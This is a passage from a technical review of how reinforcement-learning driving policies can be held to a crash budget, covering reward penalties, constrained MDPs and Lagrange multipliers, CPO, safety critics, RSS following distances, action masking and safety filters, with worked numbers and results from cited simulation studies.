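The interaction-constrained method in *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) learns from recorded driving split into chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. A chunk that contains a collision scores −5. In a clean chunk, each step earns at most one point for progress, for a maximum of 27.5 points with a discount factor of 0.99. One clean chunk followed by a crash therefore scores more than parking, and the break-even point is 5/27.5, or 0.18 clean chunks per crash. At the paper's default speed limit of 50 km/h, that is one crash per 30 metres. Raising the break-even distance to 829,000 km per crash would take a penalty of about 510 million points.

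A car that crashes also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Chen and colleagues end the scene at a collision, and Selim and colleagues stop counting rewards after one. This loss matters when a moving car has to choose between waiting and taking a risk, but it does not change the point at which driving breaks even with parking, because a parked car earns nothing later either.

Let V be the discounted value of driving on, W the part of it that the car loses by waiting, and C the collision penalty. If going now causes an immediate crash with probability q, it is worth (1 − q)V − qC, while waiting is worth V − W. Going scores higher whenever

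q < W / (V + C)

At full progress, V is 8/(1 − 0.98) = 400 points in CRAFT and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points in the interaction-constrained method. In CRAFT, a policy that waits 20 steps loses 133 points, so with a 60-point penalty, going has a higher expected reward than waiting at any crash risk below 133/460, or 29%. In the interaction-constrained method, a policy that waits for one chunk loses 27.5 points, and the threshold is 27.5/105, or 26%.

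In both cases, the lost future reward deters crashes far more than the penalty does. But discounting limits that loss, so a crash never lowers the total discounted reward by more than the value of about 58 steps of full progress in CRAFT, or 105 in the interaction-constrained method. CRAFT's two-second simulations leave out most of this loss because they count nothing beyond their 20 steps. The full calculation applies to two of the comparison methods in the same paper, which train directly on the reward from complete drives.

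Both methods rely on more than the reward to prevent crashes. CRAFT has a second signal, which deducts 5 points for a collision during an actual drive in the simulator and gives no points for progress. Chen and colleagues rescale both signals before combining them, so the complete method has no single ratio of crash penalty to progress reward. Adding the second signal raised one policy's success rate from 48.2% to 50.5% on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult CARLA scenarios. Because the policy still fails about half of the scenarios, setting a penalty suited to one crash per 829,000 km is probably not the most urgent problem.

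Selim and colleagues restrain their policy by penalising manoeuvres that fit poorly with the recorded behaviour of the surrounding traffic. Ordinary driving records presumably contain very few crashes, so staying close to them may prevent more collisions than the 5-point penalty does. On hard scenarios with responsive traffic, the policy scored 72.9 with all its constraints and 70.1 when trained on reward without them. The score also measures progress and comfort, so it does not show how many collisions the constraints prevented.

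### Putting a price on a crash

Knox and colleagues also suggest a less arbitrary way to set the penalty: express everything in the reward in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

If each kilometre of driving is worth $1 to everyone concerned, and deaths are the only harm counted, the reward breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km, about 13 times the US death rate for 2025. If a kilometre is worth $2, the break-even death rate doubles. The same applies to any reward that adds up points. Adding a bonus for smooth driving, for example, makes each kilometre worth more and so raises the break-even crash rate, even if the collision penalty stays the same.

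## How can a collision budget be written into the learning problem?

A designer can count crashes in a separate total and set a limit on it. A bonus for smooth driving may then change how the car drives within the limit, but it does not raise the tolerated crash rate.

### A separate total for crashes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a second signal. At each step the car receives a reward and also a cost. For a collision budget, the cost is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Kushwaha and colleagues, the task is to maximise the expected total reward J(π) while keeping

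J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs with separate limits, such as one for collisions and one for running red lights.

If an episode ends at its first crash, its total undiscounted cost is 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise, so the average cost equals the probability of a crash. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this equality to turn a limit on average cost into a limit on the probability of failure.

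The equality fails if costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash at the end of a 25-second drive adds only 0.08 to the total, so a limit of one in a million would allow about 12 such crashes per million drives. The equality also fails if the drive continues after a crash. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 50 steps can accumulate a cost of 50, so the average cost no longer shows what share of drives included a crash.

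The designer also needs to convert a budget per kilometre into a limit per drive. For a 400-metre drive, one crash per 829,000 km gives d = 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. If drives vary in length, the designer can charge 1 for each crash, subtract 1/829,000 for each kilometre driven, and require the average total to be zero or less. A policy could exploit this by taking long detours on empty roads to offset the risks it takes at busy junctions.

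### Letting training set the price

The most common way to solve a CMDP brings back the crash penalty but lets the algorithm adjust its size. The adjustable penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training repeats two steps:

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's average cost, then replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α controls how fast λ changes.

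The training algorithm raises the penalty for a crash when the policy crashes more often than the limit allows, and lowers it when the policy crashes less often.

Suppose the limit is one crash per million drives, each crash carries a penalty of λ points, and there are only two policies. The bold policy averages 10 points per drive before penalties and crashes three times per million drives. The timid policy averages 8 points and never crashes. The bold policy scores higher until its expected penalty per drive, 3 × 10⁻⁶ × λ, reaches 2 points, at a λ of about 670,000. While λ is below that value, training produces the bold policy, which breaks the limit, so λ rises until training switches to the timid policy, and then λ falls again. λ settles near 670,000, but the policy keeps switching.

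The best solution is to use the bold policy on a third of drives and the timid one on the rest. This gives exactly one crash per million drives and an average of 8.67 points. Eitan Altman, whose 1999 book set out the theory of CMDPs, showed that the best policy may have to randomise in this way. A fleet doing this would meet its limit, but a third of its drives would carry three times the permitted risk.

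When there is a finite list of states and actions, expected reward and expected collisions are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the designer also knows how the traffic behaves, a linear program can find the best policy within the collision limit. Choosing the right penalty per collision gives the same answer, a result called strong duality. This requires that at least one policy can meet the limit and that training can find the best policy, or mixture of policies, for each penalty. Training a neural network on samples may not find these policies.

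Even under these assumptions, the policy may break the limit repeatedly before λ settles. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, warn that the number of violations during training may have no upper bound. In a simulator these violations harm nobody, so the size of λ is the more serious difficulty for driving. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but a learned penalty of 670,000 points for a rare crash makes training just as noisy as a fixed penalty of the same size.

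The switching in the example is an extreme case of a common complaint about multiplier updates. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* that these updates tend to cause large oscillations. Their method, DSAC-H, computes separate gradients for reward and cost, then looks near their weighted sum for a direction that improves both. In simulated multi-lane traffic, its collision rate stayed below that of the same algorithm without this step, and Zhang and colleagues describe its violations as near zero.

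However, DSAC-H keeps the weight on cost fixed at 1, so it has no way to reach a chosen crash rate. Its nominal limit is an average cost of zero, which no policy can achieve because one part of the cost, based on the distance to the edge of the road, is always positive. In practice, training favors lower cost but has no achievable level at which to stop reducing it.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to satisfy the limit after every update. It uses recent drives to measure the policy's cost and to estimate how much each action raises or lowers later cost, a quantity known as the cost advantage, A_C. It then looks for the new policy that improves reward most while meeting two conditions. The predicted cost has to stay within the limit:

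J_C(old policy) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The new policy also has to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the old one, because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others. If the old policy breaks the limit by too much for one small update to fix, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

The prediction is approximate, so the guarantee includes a margin. If the measurements are exact, the new policy's cost is at most

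d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted difference between the two policies, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 140. A crash probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is then empty. Reducing the margin to one in a million would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and training would barely move. CPO usually does much better than its worst case, but that has to be established by testing, since the theorem does not show it.

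### Predicting which actions lead to failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. During training, they raise its predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lower them for actions already in the data, so that it tends to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions.

The critic supplies the cost estimates for policy updates and also screens actions during training. The algorithm draws an action from the policy and carries it out only if the predicted risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

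With high probability, each new policy's failure rate is at most the limit, plus a sampling error and the margin by which constrained policy optimization (CPO) can exceed the limit, minus an allowance for how much the critic overestimates failure. A large enough overestimate can cancel CPO's margin, but a neural network critic is not guaranteed to overestimate by the right amount.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, including walking without falling and steering around traps. In the main comparison, the limit was a failure probability of 0.03 per episode. The method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods. In tests of different limits, failure rates dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A learner that finds out about danger only by failing cannot avoid all failures, and some occurred even with the limit set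 to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

The method would behave differently with a limit of one failure in a million. Its screening threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the limit and the previous training round's failure rate. With γ = 0.99 and no failures in that round, a limit of 0.03 gives a threshold of 0.0003, while a limit of 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁸, which is probably much smaller than the critic's errors. With the lower limit, one failure in 10,000 episodes would make the threshold negative for the next round. No action could pass, so the car would choose whichever candidate looked safest throughout that round, regardless of progress.

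### When the limit is too small to measure

All these methods compare a measured crash rate with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ per drive and each batch contains 10,000 drives.

| True crash probability | Multiple of the limit | Chance that a batch has no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 90% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 37% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.005% |

A policy that crashes at ten times the limit produces a crash-free batch about 90% of the time, and the algorithm lowers λ after each one. When a batch contains a crash, the measured rate jumps to 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the limit, and λ rises by 99 times as much as a crash-free batch lowers it. On average, λ correctly rises, by 9 × 10⁻⁶ × α per batch, where α is the step size. With a step size of 0.025, λ would take more than four million batches to rise by 1.

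A larger step size mostly solves that problem. To raise λ from zero to 670,000 in 10,000 batches, α would have to be about 7.4 million. Each crash would then add about 740 to λ, a small fraction of its final value. The 10,000 batches would contain 100 million drives and about 1,000 crashes, and Gigaflow could simulate them in a few hours. So training can find a suitable penalty for crashes, at least while the policy's crash rate is still well above the limit.

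It is harder to improve the policy at that penalty weight, because nine in ten batches contain no crash and so reward only progress, unless a learned critic estimates the risk they miss. CPO has another disadvantage. It compares only the latest measurement with the limit, so it would treat this policy as safe most of the time, whereas λ accumulates evidence from earlier batches.

A batch without a crash is also weak evidence that training has succeeded. By the rule of three, 10,000 crash-free drives rule out only crash probabilities above 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the limit. Showing that a policy meets the limit would take three million crash-free drives, with the policy unchanged throughout.

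Researchers often limit events that are more common than crashes, such as leaving the lane or coming too close to another car, but the limit then applies to those events rather than to the probability of a crash.

### Averages, probabilities, tails and certainty

When costs vary in size, it matters which feature of them the designer limits. Suppose one policy has a scrape, with a cost of 1, on one drive in 100, and another has a serious crash, with a cost of 100, on one in 10,000.

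| Quantity to limit | Policy with scrapes | Policy with serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per drive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of any cost | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of drives | 1 | 10 |
| Highest cost on any drive | 1 | 100 |

The two policies are equally safe under a limit on average cost. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a drive's cost exceeds some threshold, and with a threshold of zero it favours the policy with serious crashes. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst drives, favours the policy with scrapes. An *almost-sure constraint* requires a drive's total cost to stay within the limit with probability one. With a limit of 1, only the policy with scrapes satisfies it.

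These differences mostly disappear if the only cost is a crash that ends the drive. The chance constraint is then the same as a limit on the average cost. If fewer than 0.1% of drives end in a crash, the average cost of the worst 0.1% of drives is the crash probability divided by 0.001, so limiting that tail average to 0.001 limits the crash probability to one in a million. A tail limit becomes useful when the cost reflects severity, but it doesn't make rare crashes easier to measure.

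### Keeping track of damage

When the limit is on an average, a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone can do as well as one that uses the full history. Castellano and colleagues prove that an almost-sure constraint, which has to hold on every drive, can require a policy that also uses the history.

Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Going left earns reward, causes one unit of damage and returns to the same state. Going right ends the episode. If the limit is three units of damage, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state can't follow this plan, because the state is the same every time. If it has any chance of going left, it could do so four times in a row. The only way it can be sure of staying within the limit is to go right immediately and give up the reward.

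The remedy is to add one number to the state, the damage budget that remains. Castellano and colleagues prove that this number is all the memory the policy needs. They also show how to calculate k(s, a), the smallest budget with which action a is safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next states that could occur, which gives the worst case, and the minimum is over the car's actions in that state, which gives its best response. The policy may take any action whose k is no larger than the remaining budget.

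A next state counts as possible however unlikely it is, and another driver can always cause a collision, so nearly every action needs a budget of at least one. Tracking damage makes no difference if the first crash ends the drive, because a car that is still driving has its whole budget left. Tracking damage is more useful for costs that build up over a drive, such as time spent too close to other vehicles.

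Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a remaining budget to enforce a limit on average cost. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, learns from recorded driving in three stages:

1. Ignore reward and estimate Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that the car could achieve after taking action a.
2. Add a remaining budget to the state and rule out every action whose Q exceeds it.
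3. Train the policy to maximise reward using only the actions that remain.

The cost estimate does not depend on the policy, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier and avoids the oscillations that come with one. The same trained policy can also follow different budgets.

If the outcome of every action is certain, the algorithm can simply subtract each cost as it occurs, with an adjustment for discounting. When outcomes are random, this can leave the car in a state where even the most careful driving has an expected cost above the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget with

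new budget = V(s′) + (old budget − Q(s, a)) / γ

where V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state.

For example, ignore discounting and suppose that the budget is 0.05 and the car takes an action with Q = 0.03, leaving 0.02 unused. Three times out of four, the car reaches a quiet road with V = 0.01, and the new budget is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Otherwise it reaches a dangerous merge with V = 0.09, and the new budget is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. The average new budget is still 0.05, but the budget is larger after bad luck. This is right for a limit on the average but would defeat the purpose of a limit on every drive. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that expected cost stays within the original limit if the cost estimates are exact. In random environments, the method may rule out some policies that would have met the limit.

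### Results on generated roads

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests constrained learning in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps from pieces such as ramps and roundabouts. The car incurs a cost of 1 when it hits something or leaves its lane. The long-term constraint limits the expected cost of a drive. For the short-term constraint, a second network predicts whether the next five steps will stay within safe ranges of speed, heading and time-to-collision. Each constraint has its own multiplier, with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.025.

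The policies were trained on 20 maps and tested on 20 others, in ten groups of 20 drives. The table includes two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Routes completed | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

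TRPO with a multiplier had a low cost partly because it failed to finish nearly three quarters of its routes. The two-constraint method did much better on both measures but still averaged more than one collision or lane departure per drive. The maps were deliberately difficult, with an 80% chance of an accident scene on each section of road.

A policy can complete a route without driving it safely. In a separate test of 50 drives through intersections, the two-constraint policy completed every route but still incurred an average cost of 0.64. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra cost at intersections and roundabouts to collisions that happened while their car waited to give way, because the simulated drivers did not respond intelligently. A cost that ignores fault penalises the policy for waiting, even when waiting is correct.

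Brahmanage and Kumar used nine datasets of recorded driving in MetaDrive, which varied in road difficulty and traffic density. For each dataset, they trained from three random starting points, applied three cost limits and ran 20 test drives per combination. The table gives averages over all nine datasets, with reward on a common scale and cost as a fraction of the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost as a fraction of the limit |
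|---|---|---|
| Budget-conditioned reachability | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| LSPC | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | −0.06 | 0.07 |

LSPC earned the most reward but exceeded the cost limit by 24% on average. CCAC used only 7% of its permitted cost and earned essentially no reward, so it met the limit by barely driving. Budget-conditioned reachability has the best combination of reward and safety in the table, and its average cost was within the limit on all nine sets. Some of its runs probably still exceeded the limit, because on easy roads with light traffic its cost averaged 0.94 of the limit with a spread of 0.17. Brahmanage and Kumar also used the version of their method that assumes each action has only one possible outcome, which suits the simulator better than a real road.

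### Results on recorded traffic

Recorded traffic offers a more realistic test. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used recordings from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets and had MetaDrive's background vehicles react to the car. For each dataset, they trained on 5,000 scenarios and tested on 1,000 others. Colliding and leaving the road each had a cost of 2.

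Researchers trained five constrained algorithms, including CPO and PPO with a multiplier, with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation. The policy receives this prediction along with its usual observations.

On the Waymo scenarios, the prediction reduced average cost for four of the five algorithms. The cost of P3O, which penalizes violations, fell from 1.96 to 1.25, and it reached its destination 93% of the time instead of 89%. CPO's cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52, but its success rate also fell, from 88% to 82%. On nuPlan, the prediction more than doubled the cost of two algorithms, one of them from 2.49 to 5.17. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested statistical significance across scenarios, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

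The prediction helped more clearly when the simulated lidar, which measures distances to obstacles, was noisy. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while the version with the prediction stayed below 3. A policy that learns to meet a limit with clean observations may therefore exceed it with faulty ones.

The paper states no numerical cost limit, so its results show which policies were safer but not whether any met a target. Policies tested on the other dataset could also succeed often while driving unsafely. One algorithm trained on nuPlan reached its destination in 90% of Waymo scenarios, but its average cost there was 7.61.

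Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a cost that combines the predicted chance of a collision with the harm it would do to each road user. They trained on 1,300 Waymo scenarios with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. The cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. To learn from these rare events, their algorithm more often replays past moments where its predictions of reward or cost were badly wrong, then reweights them to reduce the resulting bias.

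Only the full method met the limit of 1.0 during training. A version without selective replay failed, as did a version without the network's memory of recent traffic, although the latter's cost was fairly low. This is direct evidence that a constraint can fail when the cost signal is sparse, even if the limit is loose.

On 75 unseen scenarios, a policy trained without the ethical cost had an average risk score of 0.398 for other road users. The full method reduced it to 0.099 with a limit of 1.0 and to 0.071 with a limit of 0.6. Without the memory network, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the risk score from 0.166 to 0.213. Putting the cost into the reward as a fixed penalty gave 0.158, higher than the full method's score at either limit, though a different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap.

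These limits do not correspond to crash rates. The predicted collision probability is a danger score, since it equals 1 whenever the planned path exactly meets another vehicle's expected position, no matter how uncertain that position is. The overall cost also includes terms for how evenly the risk is shared and for the worst possible harm.

### How far these limits are from a road budget

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a limit of 0.03 over a 500-step episode. That is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per decision, about 35,000 times the road budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Their robots did not drive on roads, but their cost is one of the few here that represents a probability of failure.

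The driving experiments cover too little distance to test a crash budget for real roads, even if no drive ends in a crash. The Waymo scenarios that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used average about 130 metres, so a budget of one crash per 829,000 km allows about one crash per 6.4 million scenarios. Passing 1,000 scenarios without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the policy crashes no more than once per 43 km. Even without a crash, Li and Okhrin's 75 scenarios could rule out only crash probabilities above 4% per scenario.

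Simulator errors are another obstacle. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the recorded human drives from the Waymo dataset, the average cost was 0.16 per scenario. At 2 points per violation, that is roughly one violation every 1.6 km. Real drivers crash or leave the road far less often, so most of these violations probably come from how the simulator reconstructs the scene. Under a limit of one crash per 829,000 km, most of the training signal in this simulator would come from reconstruction errors.

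## Can rules outside the learned policy enforce the limit?

A constrained learning problem limits crashes only on average, and training can miss the limit. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed taking safety out of the learning problem to avoid the noise from large crash penalties. A neural network would learn what the car should try to do, and conventional software would plan how to do it within fixed rules.

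### Learned goals and a planner with hard constraints

The test scenario is a double merge, where two streams of traffic meet and some cars from each side have to cross to the other within about 100 metres. Drivers negotiate who goes first, and this negotiation is difficult to capture in hand-written rules.

The network chooses a target speed and a position across the road, and gives each nearby vehicle one of three labels: give way, take way or keep a distance. A planner then looks for the best trajectory for the next second, made up of ten positions 0.1 seconds apart. Trajectories score worse the further they are from the target speed or position. If the label is "give way", a trajectory also scores worse unless the car reaches the point where their paths cross at least half a second later than the other vehicle does.

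Hard constraints rule out any trajectory that leaves the road or brings the car close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. The learned goals affect only which of the remaining trajectories the car takes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human drivers, then improved it with reinforcement learning in a simulator. They reported no collision rate. Because the software and data were proprietary, they called the result a "demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment".

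One second is also too short a horizon. The cars in the example travel at 16 m/s, and they need two seconds to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². A trajectory can avoid every other vehicle for one second and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash in the next second.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out rules that look ahead until the cars have stopped. They named the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its simplest rule gives the minimum gap to a car ahead:

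d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at most at a during that time and then brakes at least at b. The front car brakes at most at B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and up to 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 40 metres.

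When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A rear-end collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula leaves enough room for this response, so the rear car never hits the front car if the assumptions hold. Similar rules cover sideways movement, oncoming traffic, right of way and places with limited visibility.

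The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 metres shorter. A rear car that started at exactly the safe distance and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would prevent this, but the safe gap would grow to 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to choose the braking values.

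Even with the right parameter values, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. It cannot stop another driver from swerving into the car.

### Removing dangerous actions before the policy chooses

Another approach, action masking, works out in advance which actions are too risky and removes them from the policy's options. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, applied it to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. They required a probability above 0.9999 that the car would reach its goal without a collision.

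They checked it with *model checking*, which calculates from a model of the traffic how likely the car is to meet the specification. For each state s and action a, the calculation finds

P(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of [ probability of s′ × max over a′ of P(s′, a′) ]

Because P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision, P(s, a) is the chance that the car reaches the goal without a collision if it takes action a in state s and drives as safely as possible afterwards. The policy may choose any action for which P exceeds 0.9999. If no action meets this threshold, the car takes the one with the highest P.

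The car had four options: brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. Bouton and colleagues divided positions into 2-metre steps and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 m/s, which gave about 160,000 combinations for the car and one other vehicle. Adding a pedestrian would have raised the number to 23 million, so they solved the vehicle and pedestrian problems separately and allowed only actions that passed both tests. If none did, the car braked hard.

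They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy.

| Policy | Collisions, pedestrian only | Collisions, car only | Collisions, both | Steps to finish, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 2.18% | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a crash penalty | 0.63% | 0.20% | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87.3 |
| Reinforcement learning among permitted actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.5 |

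The random policy shows that the mask prevented collisions without help from learning. Raising the crash penalty was a poor substitute for the mask because, at a penalty of 5 points, the unmasked policy stayed where it was.

The 0.9999 guarantee does not always carry over to the trained policy, although Bouton and colleagues say it does. The test calculates each action's risk as if the car would drive as safely as possible afterwards, but the policy may take another permitted risk at the next step. If it took a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 at each of 28 steps, every action would pass the test, but the car could crash about once in 360 turns. Subtracting each risk from the total still allowed for the turn would prevent this.

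The simulations suggest that the policy did not behave this badly, but 10,000 collision-free runs rule out only crash rates above 3 in 10,000. The threshold is also loose by road standards. If a car made one such turn per kilometre, one crash per 10,000 turns would be one per 10,000 km, about 80 times the rate allowed by a budget of one per 829,000 km.

### Correcting actions while the car drives

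A safety filter checks actions during the drive instead of relying on a table of permitted actions prepared beforehand. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) separates the fallback policy, which handles danger, from the intervention mechanism, which determines when and how to apply that policy.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or more when the car is safe. It could be the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a required clearance. At each step, the filter does the following:

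1. Calculate the current margin h.
2. Predict the margin that would follow from the policy's proposed action.
3. If the predicted margin is at least (1 − λ)h, carry out the action unchanged.
4. Otherwise, find the closest action that meets this condition and carry that out instead.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth in each step, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

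This works only if an action that meets the condition always exists. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains why it may not. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, choosing an action every 0.1 seconds. At a distance of 40 metres, the condition allows the gap to shrink by 8 metres in one step, but the car covers only 2 metres, so the filter does nothing. The filter doesn't require braking until the gap is 10 metres, but with maximum braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop.

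Xu and colleagues solve this with a filter that simulates, at each step, every vehicle braking as hard as it can along its lane to a full stop. The filter finds the smallest gap during that manoeuvre and applies the barrier condition to it. In the example, it would start slowing the car at about 43 metres. From any state that passes the check, the car always has at least one permitted action, because full braking carries out the stop that the filter has already checked.

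They tested the filter in simulation on maps of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the junction. The policies came from an early stage of reinforcement learning, and the vehicles they controlled collided often. In the table, collisions include touching a lane boundary, and a collision between two vehicles counts twice.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 decisions |
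|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Barrier condition one step ahead | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Predicted stop, with full braking if the check fails | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Predicted stop, with the closest safe action | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a moment when no action met the condition. The new filter changed 13.7% of the policies' actions, and traffic moved faster because fewer vehicles crashed.

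In a further simulation, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the roundabout with vehicles driven by filtered policies given more training. These vehicles drove 115 km without a collision, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. By the rule of three, that distance is only enough to rule out collision rates above one per 38 km.

Making the smallest possible correction at each step may not keep the total correction small, because braking gently now can avoid braking hard later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2026) trained a network to estimate how much correction would be needed later. Using this estimate roughly halved the total correction in a simulated collision-avoidance task. The barrier condition remained a hard constraint, so errors in the network could make the filter less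 efficient but not less safe under the paper's assumptions.

### Keeping an escape plan

A *predictive safety filter* allows an action only if it can find a way to avoid a collision afterwards. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) first predicts where the vehicles would be after the proposed action, then generates 757 possible sequences of actions from that point. If at least one avoids a collision, the filter allows the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as a backup. If none does, it rejects the action and carries out the next step of the backup it stored earlier.

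The backup must end in a state that can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill, so it must be long enough for a full stop. Stopping takes the simulated vehicles up to 6.7 seconds, given their top speed of 10 m/s and maximum braking of 1.5 m/s².

Park and colleagues applied the filter to a reinforcement-learning controller at a junction without traffic lights and ran 100 test cases for each number of vehicles.

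| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with a collision, filter | Cases with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 cases with an intervention would have ended without a collision anyway. Some of these unnecessary interventions occur because the filter tries only a limited number of sequences and can miss a safe one.

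Predictive filters also run on real vehicles. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter corrected a human driver's commands on an oval track. It slowed the car before bends and kept it within the track edges. A track edge is an easier hazard to handle than another driver because its position is known and fixed.

### What a guarantee assumes

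The filters with no collisions in these tables had accurate information about every vehicle, whereas a filter on a real car has to rely on the car's sensors. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator by adding five rules, including a stopping distance based on RSS, to a driving network trained by imitation. The rules used the network's object detections, along with radar.

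Among routes with unfamiliar hazards, the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share with a fixed-object collision fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The share with a vehicle collision fell less, from 4.7% to 3.3%. The rules can act only on the output of the sensors and network, so an undetected pedestrian does not trigger the pedestrian rule.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also found that adding a second planner, which checks for overlaps between vehicles, reduced collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per km over 220 simulated routes. On a subset of 36 routes, removing only the overlap check raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. The check helped, but even with it the collision rate was far too high to meet a road-safety limit.

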